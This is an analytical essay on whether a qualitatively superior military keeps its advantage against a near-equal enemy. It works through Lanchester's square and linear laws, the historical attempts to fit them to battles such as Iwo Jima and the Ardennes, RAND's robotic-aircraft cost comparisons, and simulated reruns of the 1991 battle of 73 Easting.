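# Whether a Better Military Keeps Its Advantage Against a Near-Equal Enemy

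## What quality, numbers and lasting advantage mean

Quality is how much a force achieves per soldier or weapon, and mass is the number of soldiers and weapons a side can field, including replacements for losses. States have often tried to beat rivals of about their own size with better weapons, better-trained troops or better commanders. Historians and defence analysts disagree about how often this works and how long the advantage lasts when it does.

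A good deal of public money depends on the answer. For decades the Pentagon has bought fewer, better and more expensive weapons on the theory that technology would make up for an opponent's numbers, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*. A single F-35 fighter costs about $80 million. Some analysts now want to put more emphasis on quantity. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Burdette (2026) treats quantity versus quality as one of the contests that AI could change, and advises the US military to look for ways to use AI to take advantage of large numbers. In *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, also from RAND, Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) think that large quantities of cheap drones could let the United States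 deter or defeat a major power with bigger forces.

People who ask this question usually have China in mind. According to *The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025), the best public wargames suggest that the United States would probably win a large war with China today, but with significant losses. US forces still have key advantages in quality, while China has industrial momentum. A short war would presumably favour the United States and a long one China, so the outcome depends a lot on how long the war lasts.

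### Where quality comes from

Weapons are the most visible source of quality. A second is force employment, the doctrine and tactics with which a military uses its people and weapons. This includes whether infantry know how to take cover and whether tanks and artillery work together. The third is command judgement. Over a campaign or a whole war, it becomes strategic judgement, the skill of choosing where, when, how and whether to fight.

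This division differs a little from the usual one. In his 2004 book *Military Power*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle sorted existing theories of victory into three families: numerical preponderance, technological superiority and force employment. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) summarises the scheme. Numerical preponderance is mass, and the other two are kinds of quality. Command judgement has no separate family in the scheme, but it deserves one, because a commander can still send a well-drilled army with excellent weapons to the wrong place.

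The battle of Asculum in southern Italy illustrates the three sources. Pyrrhus, king of Epirus in north-western Greece, fought the Romans there in 279 BC. According to the Greek biographer Plutarch (*Life of Pyrrhus*, 21), they fought the first day along a fast river with wooded banks, where Pyrrhus could use neither cavalry nor elephants, and night fell without a result. Early the next day Pyrrhus sent a detachment to occupy the rough ground, which forced the Romans to fight on level ground. He put slingers and archers between the elephants and attacked in close order, and the Romans broke. Pyrrhus had his special weapon, the elephants, on both days. Mixing them with missile troops was force employment, and seizing the rough ground first was judgement.

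How long an advantage lasts depends partly on whether it comes from weapons, tactics or judgement. An enemy can buy or capture a weapon. Tactics take longer to learn because whole units have to practise them. Good judgement may be impossible to copy, but it is also hard to tell from luck until a commander has made many decisions.

### Mass, attrition and the exchange of losses

"Mass" can mean numbers, but it has another meaning in military manuals. The US Army's field manual on operations, *FM 3-0* (2022), lists mass among the principles of war and defines it as concentrating combat power at the most advantageous place and time, which a small army can do. Mass in the sense of numbers includes both what a side has on the first day and what it can keep sending. What it can keep sending matters because large-scale combat rapidly uses up stockpiles, according to the same manual.

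Attrition means wearing an enemy down by destroying its forces faster than it can replace them. The US Army holds that victory typically needs some combination of manoeuvre and attrition. A skilful army is usually better at attrition too, though people often treat attrition as an alternative to skill or manoeuvre.

The standard measure of which side is doing better is the loss-exchange ratio, which is enemy losses divided by one's own losses over the same fighting. A ratio of 3 means three enemy losses for each of one's own, though some scholars write the fraction the other way up. At Asculum, by the figures Plutarch takes from the historian Hieronymus, the Romans lost 6,000 men and Pyrrhus 3,505, a ratio of about 1.7 in Pyrrhus's favour. The figure for Pyrrhus's losses comes from his own commentaries. Plutarch also mentions a rival account by Dionysius, with one battle instead of two, no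 admitted Roman defeat and more than fifteen thousand dead. Loss figures from modern wars also often come from somebody with a stake in them.

An army can have a favorable casualty ratio and still lose the war. The Soviet Union won the Winter War against Finland in 1940 despite losing several men for every Finn lost.

### Winning battles, winning the war, keeping the lead

"The better force wins" can mean that it wins battles, that it wins the war, or that it has a lasting advantage, which is a superiority that survives the enemy's attempts to copy or counter it. Winning a war between serious opponents requires a decisive victory, a military result that ends the enemy's ability or will to continue. There is plenty of evidence for the first claim, but writers on war often use it to support the other two.

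Some invented numbers show how far apart the claims can be. Suppose two countries, Arvia and Boria, spend the same amount on defence and each begin a war with 100,000 troops. Arvia has put its money into longer training and better equipment. Every month it loses 8,000 troops and inflicts 16,000 losses, a ratio of 2 to 1. The same choices make its soldiers slow and expensive to replace, so it sends 4,000 new ones to the front each month while Boria sends 14,000. Arvia's army therefore shrinks by 4,000 a month and Boria's by 2,000. After 25 months Arvia has no army left. Boria still has 50,000 troops, though it has lost 400,000 to Arvia's 200,000 and has come off worse in every single month. (A real army does less damage as it shrinks, which would bring Arvia's end sooner. Constant rates keep the sums easy.)

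Arvia's quality was still useful, and a fairly small improvement would have won it the war. If it had inflicted 18,000 losses a month, or 2.25 to 1, the two armies would have run out together. At 20,000 a month, or 2.5 to 1, Boria's army would have run out in the seventeenth month, and Arvia would have kept a third of its own.

Suppose Boria develops a countermeasure, meaning a weapon, tactic or precaution that reduces the effect of an enemy's innovation. It arrives after six months and lowers the ratio from 2.5 back to 2. Arvia has the better of the fighting throughout and is on course to win until the countermeasure arrives, but it loses again in month 25, when Boria still has 26,000 troops in the field.

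Pyrrhus was in much the same position. Plutarch says he told a well-wisher after Asculum that with one more such victory "we shall be utterly ruined". He had lost a great part of the army he brought to Italy and nearly all his friends and generals. He had nobody left to summon from home, while the Romans replaced their losses quickly and easily. In losing his generals, he also lost some of the quality that had helped him win.

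The historian Cathal Nolan of Boston University thinks that most big wars have been won by the side that could absorb early defeats and fight on. In the Quartz essay *Modern wars are won by grinding, not by genius*, he points out that Hannibal won at Cannae, Napoleon at Austerlitz and Hitler at Sedan and Kiev, and that all of them lost in the end. *How Do Wars End?*, from IRSEM, the French military academy's research institute, makes a similar point about wars since 1815, that battles have rarely ended them and have mostly been stages in a longer process of exhaustion.

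Nolan's list is weaker evidence against quality than it looks. It names famous winners of battles who later lost, and leaves out those who won a battle and then the war, as Prussia did against Austria in 1866. It also depends on what counts as the war. Austerlitz knocked Austria out of the fighting within weeks, and Napoleon's final defeat came a decade later against a much larger coalition. Nolan's book is more careful than the essay. According to a Modern War Institute review, *Cathal J. Nolan, The Allure of Battle*, the book found that decisive battles were rare in great-power wars from the seventeenth century to the twentieth. A passage quoted in RealClearHistory's *How Wars Are Won and Lost* (2017) allows for "quick and complete victory if circumstances and events work out just right". Such victories still need explaining even if they are rare, especially if a state thinks it can arrange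 one.

### Who counts as a near-peer

A near-peer is an adversary judged to have roughly comparable resources, technology and organisation. The judgment must be made before the fighting, so that the outcome doesn't affect it.

Whether two militaries are near-peers should be judged without using the result of their war. Many observers rated France a match for Germany in the spring of 1940, and it fell in six weeks, which is an obvious counterexample to the claim that near-peers never beat each other quickly. A defender of the claim can reply that France evidently wasn't a near-peer, since its command was slow and its doctrine was bad. That may be true, but if the speed of the defeat is what proves the weakness, then every quick loser no longer counts as a near-peer, and no war could ever count against the claim. The claim would also be useless to anyone deciding whether to start or risk a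 war, who has to assess the enemy without knowing the result.

Believers in quality can cheat in the same way. Whenever a superior force fails to win, they can say that it wasn't superior enough.

Two militaries should be compared on measures fixed in advance: population, economic output, available troops and weapons, the generation of their equipment, and what informed people said at the time. Organisation is hard to assess because so little of it is visible in peacetime. If two militaries must match in skill and command to count as near-peers, no difference in quality remains to test. "Comparable" therefore has to mean roughly equal in resources and in the general level of technology and organisation, even if one side is better at using them.

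Judgements of the two sides made before a war are often wrong. Before the 1991 Gulf War, forecasters overestimated American casualties, most of them by more than ten times. Iraq was not a near-peer of the United States on any sensible measure of resources, but the error shows that a large gap in quality can stay hidden until fighting begins. If a war between near-equals produces a similar surprise, it belongs in the evidence, and reclassifying the loser afterwards as something less than a near-equal would wrongly exclude it.

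Current usage is looser than this. Hooker (2026), in *The State of the US Army*, applies "near-peer" to both Russia and China, as American defence writers generally do. An opinion article in The National Interest, *In a Fight Over Taiwan, China Is No 'Near Peer' Adversary*, says the Pentagon has no formal definition of the term and argues that the label flatters the country using it. In the Taiwan Strait, close to Chinese bases and missiles and far from American ones, the United States would be the near-peer and China the stronger side. The article expected that US forces would fail to stop an invasion, whereas *The Arsenal of Democracy* judges that they would probably win a large war. The disagreement can't be settled here, but it shows that calling a country a "near-peer" means little without specifying where and when.

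### The argument for quality

The case that a better military will beat a near-equal enemy needs four premises:

1. Quality yields a better loss-exchange ratio.
2. That ratio outweighs the enemy's numbers and replacements.
3. The decision comes before the enemy copies or counters the advantage.
4. Victory in the field produces the political result the winner wanted.

In the first version of the invented war, Arvia met the first premise but not the second. In the last version, it did not meet the third. The fourth premise is there because, according to the US Army's manual, the object of war is to impose one's will on the enemy in pursuit of policy objectives, and destroying an army does not always achieve that.

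The second and third premises are linked, because a higher ratio shortens the war and so leaves less time for copying. If Boria's countermeasure had arrived after only six months, Arvia would have had to inflict nearly 31,000 losses a month to finish in time, a ratio of almost 4 to 1. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester devised equations for how large a ratio a given edge in weapons can produce and how much inferiority in numbers it can offset.

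There is also a way round the second premise as I've stated it so far in numbers.

An army can collapse long before it runs out of soldiers, and the US Army's manual lists dislocating, isolating and disintegrating an enemy's forces alongside destroying them. An attacker who cuts an army off from its supplies and headquarters may never need to inflict losses faster than the army can replace them. The second premise should therefore be broadened to require that the advantage either outpace the enemy's replacements or break up the enemy's forces before replacements matter.

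In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that even a machine with superhuman judgement would easily satisfy all four premises. Weisiger grants that it would find the route through a prepared defence with the fewest losses, but still expects heavy losses. Its drones and other equipment would need constant resupply, and opponents would work on countermeasures, as both sides in Ukraine have done with jamming and netting against drones. The United States also failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a shortage of military capacity. Weisiger still expects real gains, and larger ones against militaries unprepared for modern battle.

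Those objections come from past wars, so their strength depends on how well each premise has held up in those wars. The first premise can be tested against combat models and casualty records, the second against recruitment and production, the third against the history of imitation, and the fourth against settlements and occupations. It makes sense to test them in that order on wars between human commanders before asking what an AI with better strategic judgement would change.

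## How large a numerical deficit better weapons can offset

Arvia and Boria traded losses at a fixed ratio every month. In a real war, the ratio shifts with the numbers on each side, because a bigger army has more people shooting. Lanchester's equations account for this. He published them in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916) as part of an argument about how to use aircraft. Military analysts still use many modified forms of them to calculate attrition.

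Side A has A fighters and side B has B fighters, which can be soldiers, tanks or aircraft. Side A's kill rate, α, is the number of enemies each of its fighters destroys in a day, and β is the same rate for side B. If α is four times β, side A has a fourfold edge in quality.

### Aimed fire and the square law

Suppose that everyone on both sides can see the enemy, aims at one target, and switches to another as soon as the first goes down. A's daily losses then depend only on how many B fighters are shooting and how good they are:

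dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A's numbers change, and the minus sign means that they fall. Multiply the first equation by αA and the second by βB, and the right-hand sides become identical, both −αβAB. So αA(dA/dt) equals βB(dB/dt) at every moment, and integrating over the battle gives the square law:

αA² − βB² = constant

B runs out of fighters first if the constant is positive, and A does if it is negative. Each army's size is squared because an army twice as large does twice the damage and also takes twice as much damage to destroy. Doubling an army is therefore worth as much as making every soldier four times as effective.

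The law also gives the number of survivors. If 100 fighters meet 50 of the same quality, and both kill rates are set to 1, the constant is 10,000 − 2,500 = 7,500. The larger side destroys all 50 opponents and finishes with √7,500, or about 87, fighters, a loss of 13. Someone who saw only the casualty figures would probably conclude that the larger side had much better soldiers.

### Area fire, duels and the linear law

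Now suppose that gunners know only roughly where the enemy is and shell the whole area. Each shell does more damage if there are more people in the area, so losses depend on the number of targets as well as the number of guns:

dA/dt = −βAB

dB/dt = −αAB

The kill rates are now much smaller numbers because they apply to every pairing of a shooter with a target. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dA/dB = β/α, so the ratio of losses stays the same whatever the sizes of the two armies, and αA − βB is constant. Under this linear law, doubling an army's size is worth only as much as doubling its quality.

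Hand-to-hand fighting gives the same result. If soldiers pair off in duels, or fight on a front so narrow that the extra troops must wait behind it, the larger side can't put several soldiers against one, and skill alone determines the ratio of losses. Analysts usually associate the linear law with ancient warfare and the square law with modern firearms.

The two laws give very different answers to the question of how much inferiority in numbers an edge in quality can offset:

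| Edge in quality | Deficit offset under the square law | Deficit offset under the linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 16 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 |

The two sides need not fight under the same law. *The Artificially Intelligent Deeply learned from Historical Battle data* (Das, 2024) describes a mixed case that S. J. Deitchman proposed in 1962 as a model of an ambush. The ambushers can see their targets and aim, while their victims can only fire into the area where the ambushers are hiding. If 100 ambushers are scattered over ground with 10,000 possible hiding places, and both sides have the same rifles and marksmanship, then by these equations the ambushers can hold off about 1,400 opponents as long as they stay hidden while they shoot, compared with 100 in the open. No plausible improvement in rifles would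 help as much, which is one reason to take RAND's advice to invest in deception seriously.

### Three hundred good aircraft against 950 cheap ones

The RAND report by Burdette and six colleagues applies the square law to a choice that air forces now face. In the example as ScienceBlog reports it, one side has 300 superb autonomous jets and the other has 950 simpler, cheaper aircraft. Each of the better jets is nine times as lethal as a simpler one, and the winner depends on which law is used. Under the square law, the comparison is 9 × 300², or 810,000, against 950², or 902,500, so the simpler force wins with about 304 aircraft left. Under the linear law, it is 9 × 300, or 2,700, against 950, so the better force wins with about 194 left.

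ScienceBlog describes the better jets as killing nine enemies for every one they lose. Under the square law, that is true only when the two sides have equal numbers. Against 950 opponents, the 300 jets at first kill fewer than three for each loss, and they average about 2.2 over the whole fight. If they killed nine for every loss throughout, they would destroy all 950 and lose only 106.

The example is also close to the break-even point of 900 cheap aircraft. Against 850, the jets would win with about 99 left. If the 950 arrive in two waves of 475, the jets beat both waves and still have about 200 left. Under the square law, splitting an enemy into two equal parts and fighting them one after the other helps exactly as much as doubling the lethality of one's own force. A good commander can make up for a large shortage of aircraft this way, provided the enemy can be tricked into dividing its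 force.

RAND's historical comparison puts the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, at the same ninefold edge, with roughly nine times the lethality of the American P-51D Mustang in 1945. By the square law, three Mustangs for every jet would have cancelled that edge. The report suggests that nine to one is probably about as good as any side can get against a sophisticated peer.

One pair of aircraft from the last months of a war is weak evidence for this estimate. The jets and the Mustangs were also doing different jobs. Zimmer's account of the raid on Berlin of March 18, 1945, describes more than 1,220 Allied bombers and scores of Mustangs facing heavy flak as well as the jets. A jet pilot attacking a bomber isn't trying to shoot down its escort, so the kills on such a day are a poor guide to a straight fight between fighters. Allied pilots also learned to catch the jets during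 takeoff or landing, when they couldn't use their top speed. Still, an error in the estimated edge has a limited effect, because the number of Mustangs needed per jet grows only with the square root of that edge. About 2.4 would have been enough if the true edge was six, and about 3.5 if it was twelve.

RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. A robotic aircraft has no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, and its owner can store it for years like a missile instead of paying pilots to keep in practice. If the crewed jet is nine times as lethal, RAND's upper limit, three robots match it under the square law, for about 64 percent of its price. Under the linear law it takes nine robots, at almost twice its price. In the past, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more in total to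 make up for worse equipment, but RAND claims that this could reverse. Its estimate compares a robot with a crewed jet, so the price gap could be a good deal smaller if both sides fly robots, as in the 300 against 950 example.

Cheap weapons have also become more accurate. The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" for one-way attack drones that can hit targets that once required an expensive cruise missile. If cheap drones keep catching up in accuracy, a ninefold edge will be harder to get.

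Montgomery, Sharp and Hacker (2024), in *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own*, are more sceptical of cheap mass. They treat American plans to stop a Chinese invasion of Taiwan with swarms of unmanned weapons as a gamble. They emphasise the "virtual attrition" that superior weapons cause, which is the effectiveness an enemy loses by guarding against them, for instance by flying extra escorts or keeping its ships farther from shore. Lanchester's equations include only what a weapon destroys, so they undervalue weapons that the enemy works hard to avoid.

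### Testing the laws on real battles

A proper test of which law best fits real battles needs daily records of both sides' strength and losses, and very few such records exist.

*A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel, 1954) uses data from the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945. Engel knew how many Americans landed and how many became casualties each day, but knew only that Japanese strength started at 21,500 and ended at practically zero. The Japanese were neither reinforced nor withdrawn, so Engel divided their total losses by the sum of the daily American strengths to get 0.0106 Japanese lost per American per day. Engel used that rate to estimate how many Japanese remained each day, and then calculated that each had put 0.0544 Americans out of action per day. A curve based on the two rates closely matched the actual American numbers.

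By those figures, a Japanese defender was about five times as effective as an American attacker. The island's caves and concrete contributed a lot to this, as did mortars that the defenders had already ranged on the beaches. Under the square law, a fivefold edge in effectiveness offsets a numerical deficit of about 2.3 to 1. The Americans landed 73,000 troops, or 3.4 for every defender, and took the island with about 21,000 casualties, close to the size of the garrison.

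Engel judged by eye how well his square-law curve fit the Battle of Iwo Jima. Stymfal (2022) measured the fit and tested billions of alternatives by computer in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, Engel's curve scored 0.9937 and the best square-law curve scored 0.9944. The best linear-law curve scored 0.9027, which is lower but would still count as a good fit in most social science. A wide range of other equations scored above 0.99.

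In the square-law fit to the Iwo Jima casualty records, a Japanese soldier was worth five Americans. In the linear-law fit to the same records, the two sides' kill rates were almost identical, at 2.30 and 2.28 millionths, so he was worth one. An estimate of how much better one side's soldiers were is therefore only as reliable as the law used to make it, and the same is true of estimates for the Me 262.

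Stymfal attributes the large number of good fits to the missing Japanese records. A model had to match the American numbers day by day, but its Japanese numbers could follow almost any path from 21,500 to zero. Iwo Jima was also an unusually simple battle, a continuous fight to the death in which neither side switched between attack and defence. If the square law failed there, it would probably fail in other battles too.

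Hartley and Helmbold (1995), in *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, tested the square law on the Inchon-Seoul campaign of the Korean War, using three statistical methods. Das notes that they too had data for only one side. A single square-law battle with constant kill rates did not fit the data. Three consecutive square-law battles, with new kill rates every six or seven days, did fit. But so did three consecutive battles under a much cruder model, in which a side loses the same number of people every day no matter how many are fighting. Hartley and Helmbold concluded that nobody had proved or disproved the square law as a general rule of attrition.

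Better data exist for the Ardennes, where Germany attacked the Allies in the winter of 1944, and for Kursk, the enormous German-Soviet tank battle of 1943. In both cases there are daily figures for both sides. To use them, the analyst Jerome Bracken wrote a general equation in 1995 that has both laws as special cases:

dA/dt = −βA^q B^p

with a mirror image for B. If p is 1 and q is 0, this is the square law, and if both are 1 it is the linear law. There is also a logarithmic law, with p at 0 and q at 1, in which each side loses a fixed share of its own troops however many enemies it faces. Disease works roughly like that. Bracken looked for the values of p and q that best matched the Ardennes, and according to Stymfal the linear law did best.

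Other analysts studied the same campaign and disagreed. Ronald Fricker, in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), used data from the entire campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. Das reports that Wiper, Pettit and Young, in a Bayesian reanalysis, preferred the logarithmic law or a mixture of it with the linear one. Hung, Yang and colleagues, in *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign* (2005), returned to the square law, adding one factor for which side was attacking and another for when the roles changed.

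In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Lucas and Turkes (2004) mapped how well many combinations of p and q explained the daily losses, whereas earlier analysts had mostly reported only the best fit. A variety of combinations fitted about equally well, which explains why a small change in the statistical method or in the choice of days was enough to change which law fitted best. None of the basic laws fitted particularly well, and none consistently beat the others.

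Larger collections of battles contain less detail but support the same conclusion. *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (Dupuy Institute, 2018) reports that force ratios were poor predictors of success both in Daniel Willard's collection of land battles from 1618 to 1905 and in a set of Second World War engagements. If Lanchester was right that modern firearms moved war from the linear law to the square law, the relation between force ratios and losses should have changed around 1900. The Dupuy Institute compared battles from 1600 to 1900 with battles from 1904 to 1991 and found no significant change.

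It also found no support for several versions of the rule that an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, from the US Army War College, traces that rule, which soldiers treat as almost sacred, to Lanchester's conclusion that forces should mass on the objective.

Numbers can matter a great deal despite the weak link between odds and victory, because commanders choose their battles. An outnumbered general who expects to lose usually retreats, so the outnumbered armies that do fight tend to have a good position, a planned surprise or better troops.

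The evidence from air combat is the most relevant to RAND's example. In the Royal Air Force's *Air Power Review*, Horwood, MacKay and Price tested the square law on data from various air campaigns. They found that air combat did not follow it, but did show a consistent difference between attacking and defending. RAND's example therefore rests on a law that past air combat has not followed, though this doesn't establish that the linear law holds in the air or that the 300 jets would win. Future aircraft might follow the square law more closely if shared sensors let every one of them shoot at any target, or less closely if decoys and jamming make real targets hard to identify.

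### Why no single law holds

Most of an army is not shooting at any given moment, but its strength figures include drivers, cooks, reserves and whole divisions holding quiet stretches of the front. A law based on the number of people shooting will fit badly if the analyst uses the number present. At Iwo Jima, part of the American force spent the first four days taking Mount Suribachi in the south. Stymfal thinks this did not weaken the northern attack, because there was no room there to use more troops. At Kursk, Lucas and Dinges got their best results by counting only combat units and splitting the battle into phases, and the linear law then fit best.

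Bracken sensibly argued that the square law should hold when both sides concentrate their forces, so that most of one army can fire on most of the other. The linear law should hold when the campaign is a collection of small engagements and the side with more troops overall usually doesn't have more of them on the spot. Most campaigns include both kinds of fighting, in proportions that change from week to week.

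Both laws treat kill rates as constant, but they change during a war. An army that switches to defense benefits from trenches and prepared fire, weather grounds aircraft, and units get tired. When Stymfal calculated the Japanese kill rate at Iwo Jima for each day, it varied widely, even though a constant rate reproduced the overall troop-strength curve almost perfectly. That close fit is weak evidence for a constant rate, because troop strength on a besieged island changes smoothly and a smooth curve is easy to match.

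### What the equations are still good for

According to the Dupuy Institute, combat modellers have built elaborate simulations while knowing very little, empirically, about how combat works. Modellers have long called this the "base of sand" problem, and Lanchester's equations are part of it. The equations can't forecast a battle, so a planner who enters two kill rates can't rely on the number of survivors they give.

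Lanchester equations help show what an argument about numbers and quality depends on. In Bracken's general equation, the exponent on numbers is k = 1 + p − q, which is 2 for the square law and 1 for the linear law. Side A wins if αA^k is greater than βB^k, where A and B are the sizes of the two forces and α and β are their quality. For any positive k, the largest numerical disadvantage (B/A) that side A's quality can offset is therefore (α/β)^(1/k).

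For RAND's 300 jets and 950 cheap aircraft, the cheap force wins only if k is above about 1.9, which is nearly the full square law. Stymfal's best fit to Iwo Jima gives 2.05, which is high enough, but Bracken's result for the Ardennes gives about 1, which is far too low. The case for mass is stronger if the two sides have equal budgets. With 4.7 robots for every crewed jet, and a ninefold edge for the jet, the robots win whenever k is above about 1.4. A defence ministry could therefore buy the robots even if it thought the square law was only roughly true, but it would have to be more careful if it expected to fight in many small, scattered engagements.

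One-way attack drones fit Lanchester's equations even less well. His model assumes that both sides fire continuously, as *Drones and the Changing Character of War* points out, whereas drones may arrive all at once and never fire again. The damage then depends on how many get past the defences. If a ship can shoot down 90 drones in the time available, an attack with 100 scores 10 hits and an attack with 120 scores 30, so a fifth more drones triples the damage. Improving the defence has a similarly large effect, because a ship that can shoot down 110 drones takes only 10 hits from the larger attack. When the number of drones is close to the number the ship can shoot down, small differences in numbers or quality matter far more than even the square law predicts.

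In ordinary fighting, according to the equations, weapons that are each nine times as effective can probably offset a numerical deficit of somewhere between three to one and nine to one. The lower figure comes from the square law, which fits open, concentrated combat, and the higher one from the linear law, which fits combat where forces are scattered or can only partly see each other. The deficit against a near-equal enemy is unlikely to be that large. If the enemy has 1.5 times as many weapons, the better weapons need to be 2.25 times as effective to offset the deficit under the square law, and 1.5 times as effective under the linear law.

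Gaining the advantage is the harder part. Lanchester combined everything that makes one fighter more effective than another into a single number. At Iwo Jima, the Japanese advantage per fighter, which may have been fivefold, came mostly from digging in, and the Americans had the better equipment.

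## How skill and technology combine in battle

Lanchester's single number for quality makes good weapons and good soldiers interchangeable. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) argues instead that the effect of each depends on the other. On this view, advanced weapons mainly make mistakes more damaging. They are devastating against an army that leaves its tanks in plain sight but much less effective against one that hides them. As weapons improve, the gap between skilled and unskilled armies should therefore widen, while battles between equally skilled armies should turn out much as they did before.

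Biddle's evidence comes from the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Iraq's army was much weaker than the coalition's, so the war doesn't directly show how near-equals fare against each other. But analysts used unusually detailed records of one battle to estimate what the same American weapons would have done against a better army.

### Why so few Coalition soldiers died

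The Coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, also a lopsided victory, was more than ten times as high, and Germany's in Poland and France in 1939–40 was more than twenty times as high.

Air power, the usual explanation for the Coalition's low losses in the 1991 Gulf War, does not seem to explain them fully. Six weeks of bombing destroyed nearly half of Iraq's tanks in the area, but about 2,000 survived. By Biddle's lowest estimate, 600 of those tanks and 600 other armoured vehicles fought back. By comparison, the whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. In 1967, Arab armies with 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks, whereas the 1,200 or more Iraqi vehicles that fought back in 1991 destroyed about 40 Coalition vehicles.

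Better tanks don't explain the Coalition's low losses either. The US Army had M1A1s with thermal sights, which detect heat through darkness and dust. The US Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army, even though they mostly had M60A1s from the 1960s without such sights. Poor Iraqi soldiering can't fully explain the low losses, because other armies had been just as badly outclassed. Biddle's examples include the Italians in North Africa in 1941 and the Argentine conscripts in the Falklands in 1982. In both cases, the attackers' loss rate was at least ten times the Coalition's.

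Mueller (1995), in *The Perfect Enemy*, put more weight on Iraqi morale and leadership. Mueller argued that most Iraqi troops made only a token effort to fight, and that there were far fewer of them than the 545,000 American commanders claimed. A congressional report put the number at about 183,000 when the ground war began. Mueller's account fits the conscripts on the Saudi border, who surrendered in large numbers, much better than it fits the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force. Bourque, in *Correcting Myths about the Persian Gulf War*, concluded that the Guard "fought bravely but ineptly". The Guard also wasn't always outnumbered. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked a Guard brigade of about its own size in prepared positions and destroyed it in 40 minutes without taking any casualties.

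### Exposed tanks and missing warnings

Biddle's explanation starts with the Iraqis' mistakes. Western armies dig their tanks into the ground and hide the soil they remove, but the Republican Guard piled loose sand around its vehicles on the surface. In the flat desert, the piles were the only landmarks, and they showed attackers where to aim from thousands of metres away. The sand also gave no protection. American crews watched their shells pass through it, through the vehicle behind it, and keep going.

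The Iraqis' second mistake was failing to warn their main force. A defending army normally puts observation posts in front of its main position. Soldiers there can raise the alarm with a one-word radio message, and if they have agreed times for checking in, a missed check-in also serves as a warning. At the battle of 73 Easting, the Americans destroyed the Iraqi posts before their soldiers sent any message, and the Iraqi commander did not treat the silence as a warning.

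The bombing had made this second mistake much more damaging. Iraqi crews had learned that aircraft targeted vehicles, so they stayed out of theirs. When the first tank shells landed, many crews mistook them for another air raid and ran to the shelters. In one sector, nobody noticed any return fire until 18 minutes after the Americans first made contact with the main Iraqi line.

Against older weapons, the same mistakes would have done less harm. Infantry whose light machine guns are effective only to under 100 metres can't do much about a tank behind a sand pile two kilometres away. A tank that can see through a sandstorm and hit with its first shot at 3,000 metres can destroy that tank before its crew knows the battle has started. But thermal sights can't see a tank that is properly hidden below ground, and no tank gun of the time could shoot through enough solid earth to reach one.

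### The Battle of 73 Easting and its reruns

On the afternoon of February 26, 1991, three troops of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment came out of a sandstorm and ran into a dug-in Republican Guard brigade. The battle that followed is called 73 Easting, after a line on a military map. One troop, under Captain H. R. McMaster, had 9 M1 tanks and 12 Bradleys, which are lightly armoured fighting vehicles. In about 40 minutes it hit 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. By the end of the fighting, the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles and had destroyed one Bradley.

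The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, reconstructed the battle almost minute by minute from interviews, documents and a survey of the ground. Analysts then reran the battle in Janus, an Army combat simulation that tracks individual vehicles, changing a few things each time.

| Iraqi mistakes | American force | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
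| Both | As in 1991 | 2 |
| Neither | As in 1991 | Almost 50 |
| No warning only | As in 1991 | 5 |
| Exposed positions only | As in 1991 | About 2 |
| Exposed positions only | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Both | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Both | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Both | Strung-out formation | More than 25 |

In the base case, which included both Iraqi mistakes, Iraq lost 86 vehicles and the Americans lost 2, a loss-exchange ratio of 43 to 1 in the Americans' favour. With both mistakes corrected, Iraq lost about 30 vehicles and the Americans lost almost 50, more than 70 percent of the attacking force, so the ratio fell to about 0.6 to 1. The American weapons were the same in both runs.

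The difference came mostly from where the Iraqi tanks waited. In the corrected version, each tank sat at the bottom of a ramp with only the commander's hatch above ground, and drove up to expose its turret once the commander saw a target. In the sandstorm, thermal sights let the Americans see more than 1,600 metres farther than the Iraqis, but with the tanks hidden there was nothing to see at that distance. The shooting began only when the Americans were close enough for the Iraqis to see them too.

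Correcting only one mistake hardly helped. Tanks in good positions were easy targets while their crews were in the shelters, and alert crews still died if they sat behind sand piles where a thermal sight could see them. An army with a serious technological disadvantage apparently has to get nearly everything right to benefit much.

In the results, taking away American air supremacy raised American losses about as much as giving the Iraqis warning, because both changes put the Iraqi crews back in their tanks. Without thermal sights, the Americans lost 16 vehicles against a surprised and exposed enemy. They lost 39 when the Iraqis had warning, and 40 when the Americans instead lacked air supremacy.

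The attackers needed skill as well. In the last run, the regiment arrived in nine small groups three kilometres apart, as a poorly trained unit might after a long march. Each group destroyed some Iraqi vehicles at long range, but the rest fired back as the group came closer.

### How far to trust the simulation

In the Janus base case, the Americans lost two vehicles, close to the one they lost in the real battle. This is some reason to trust Janus, but a model that matches the result of a one-sided battle may still be wrong about a close one.

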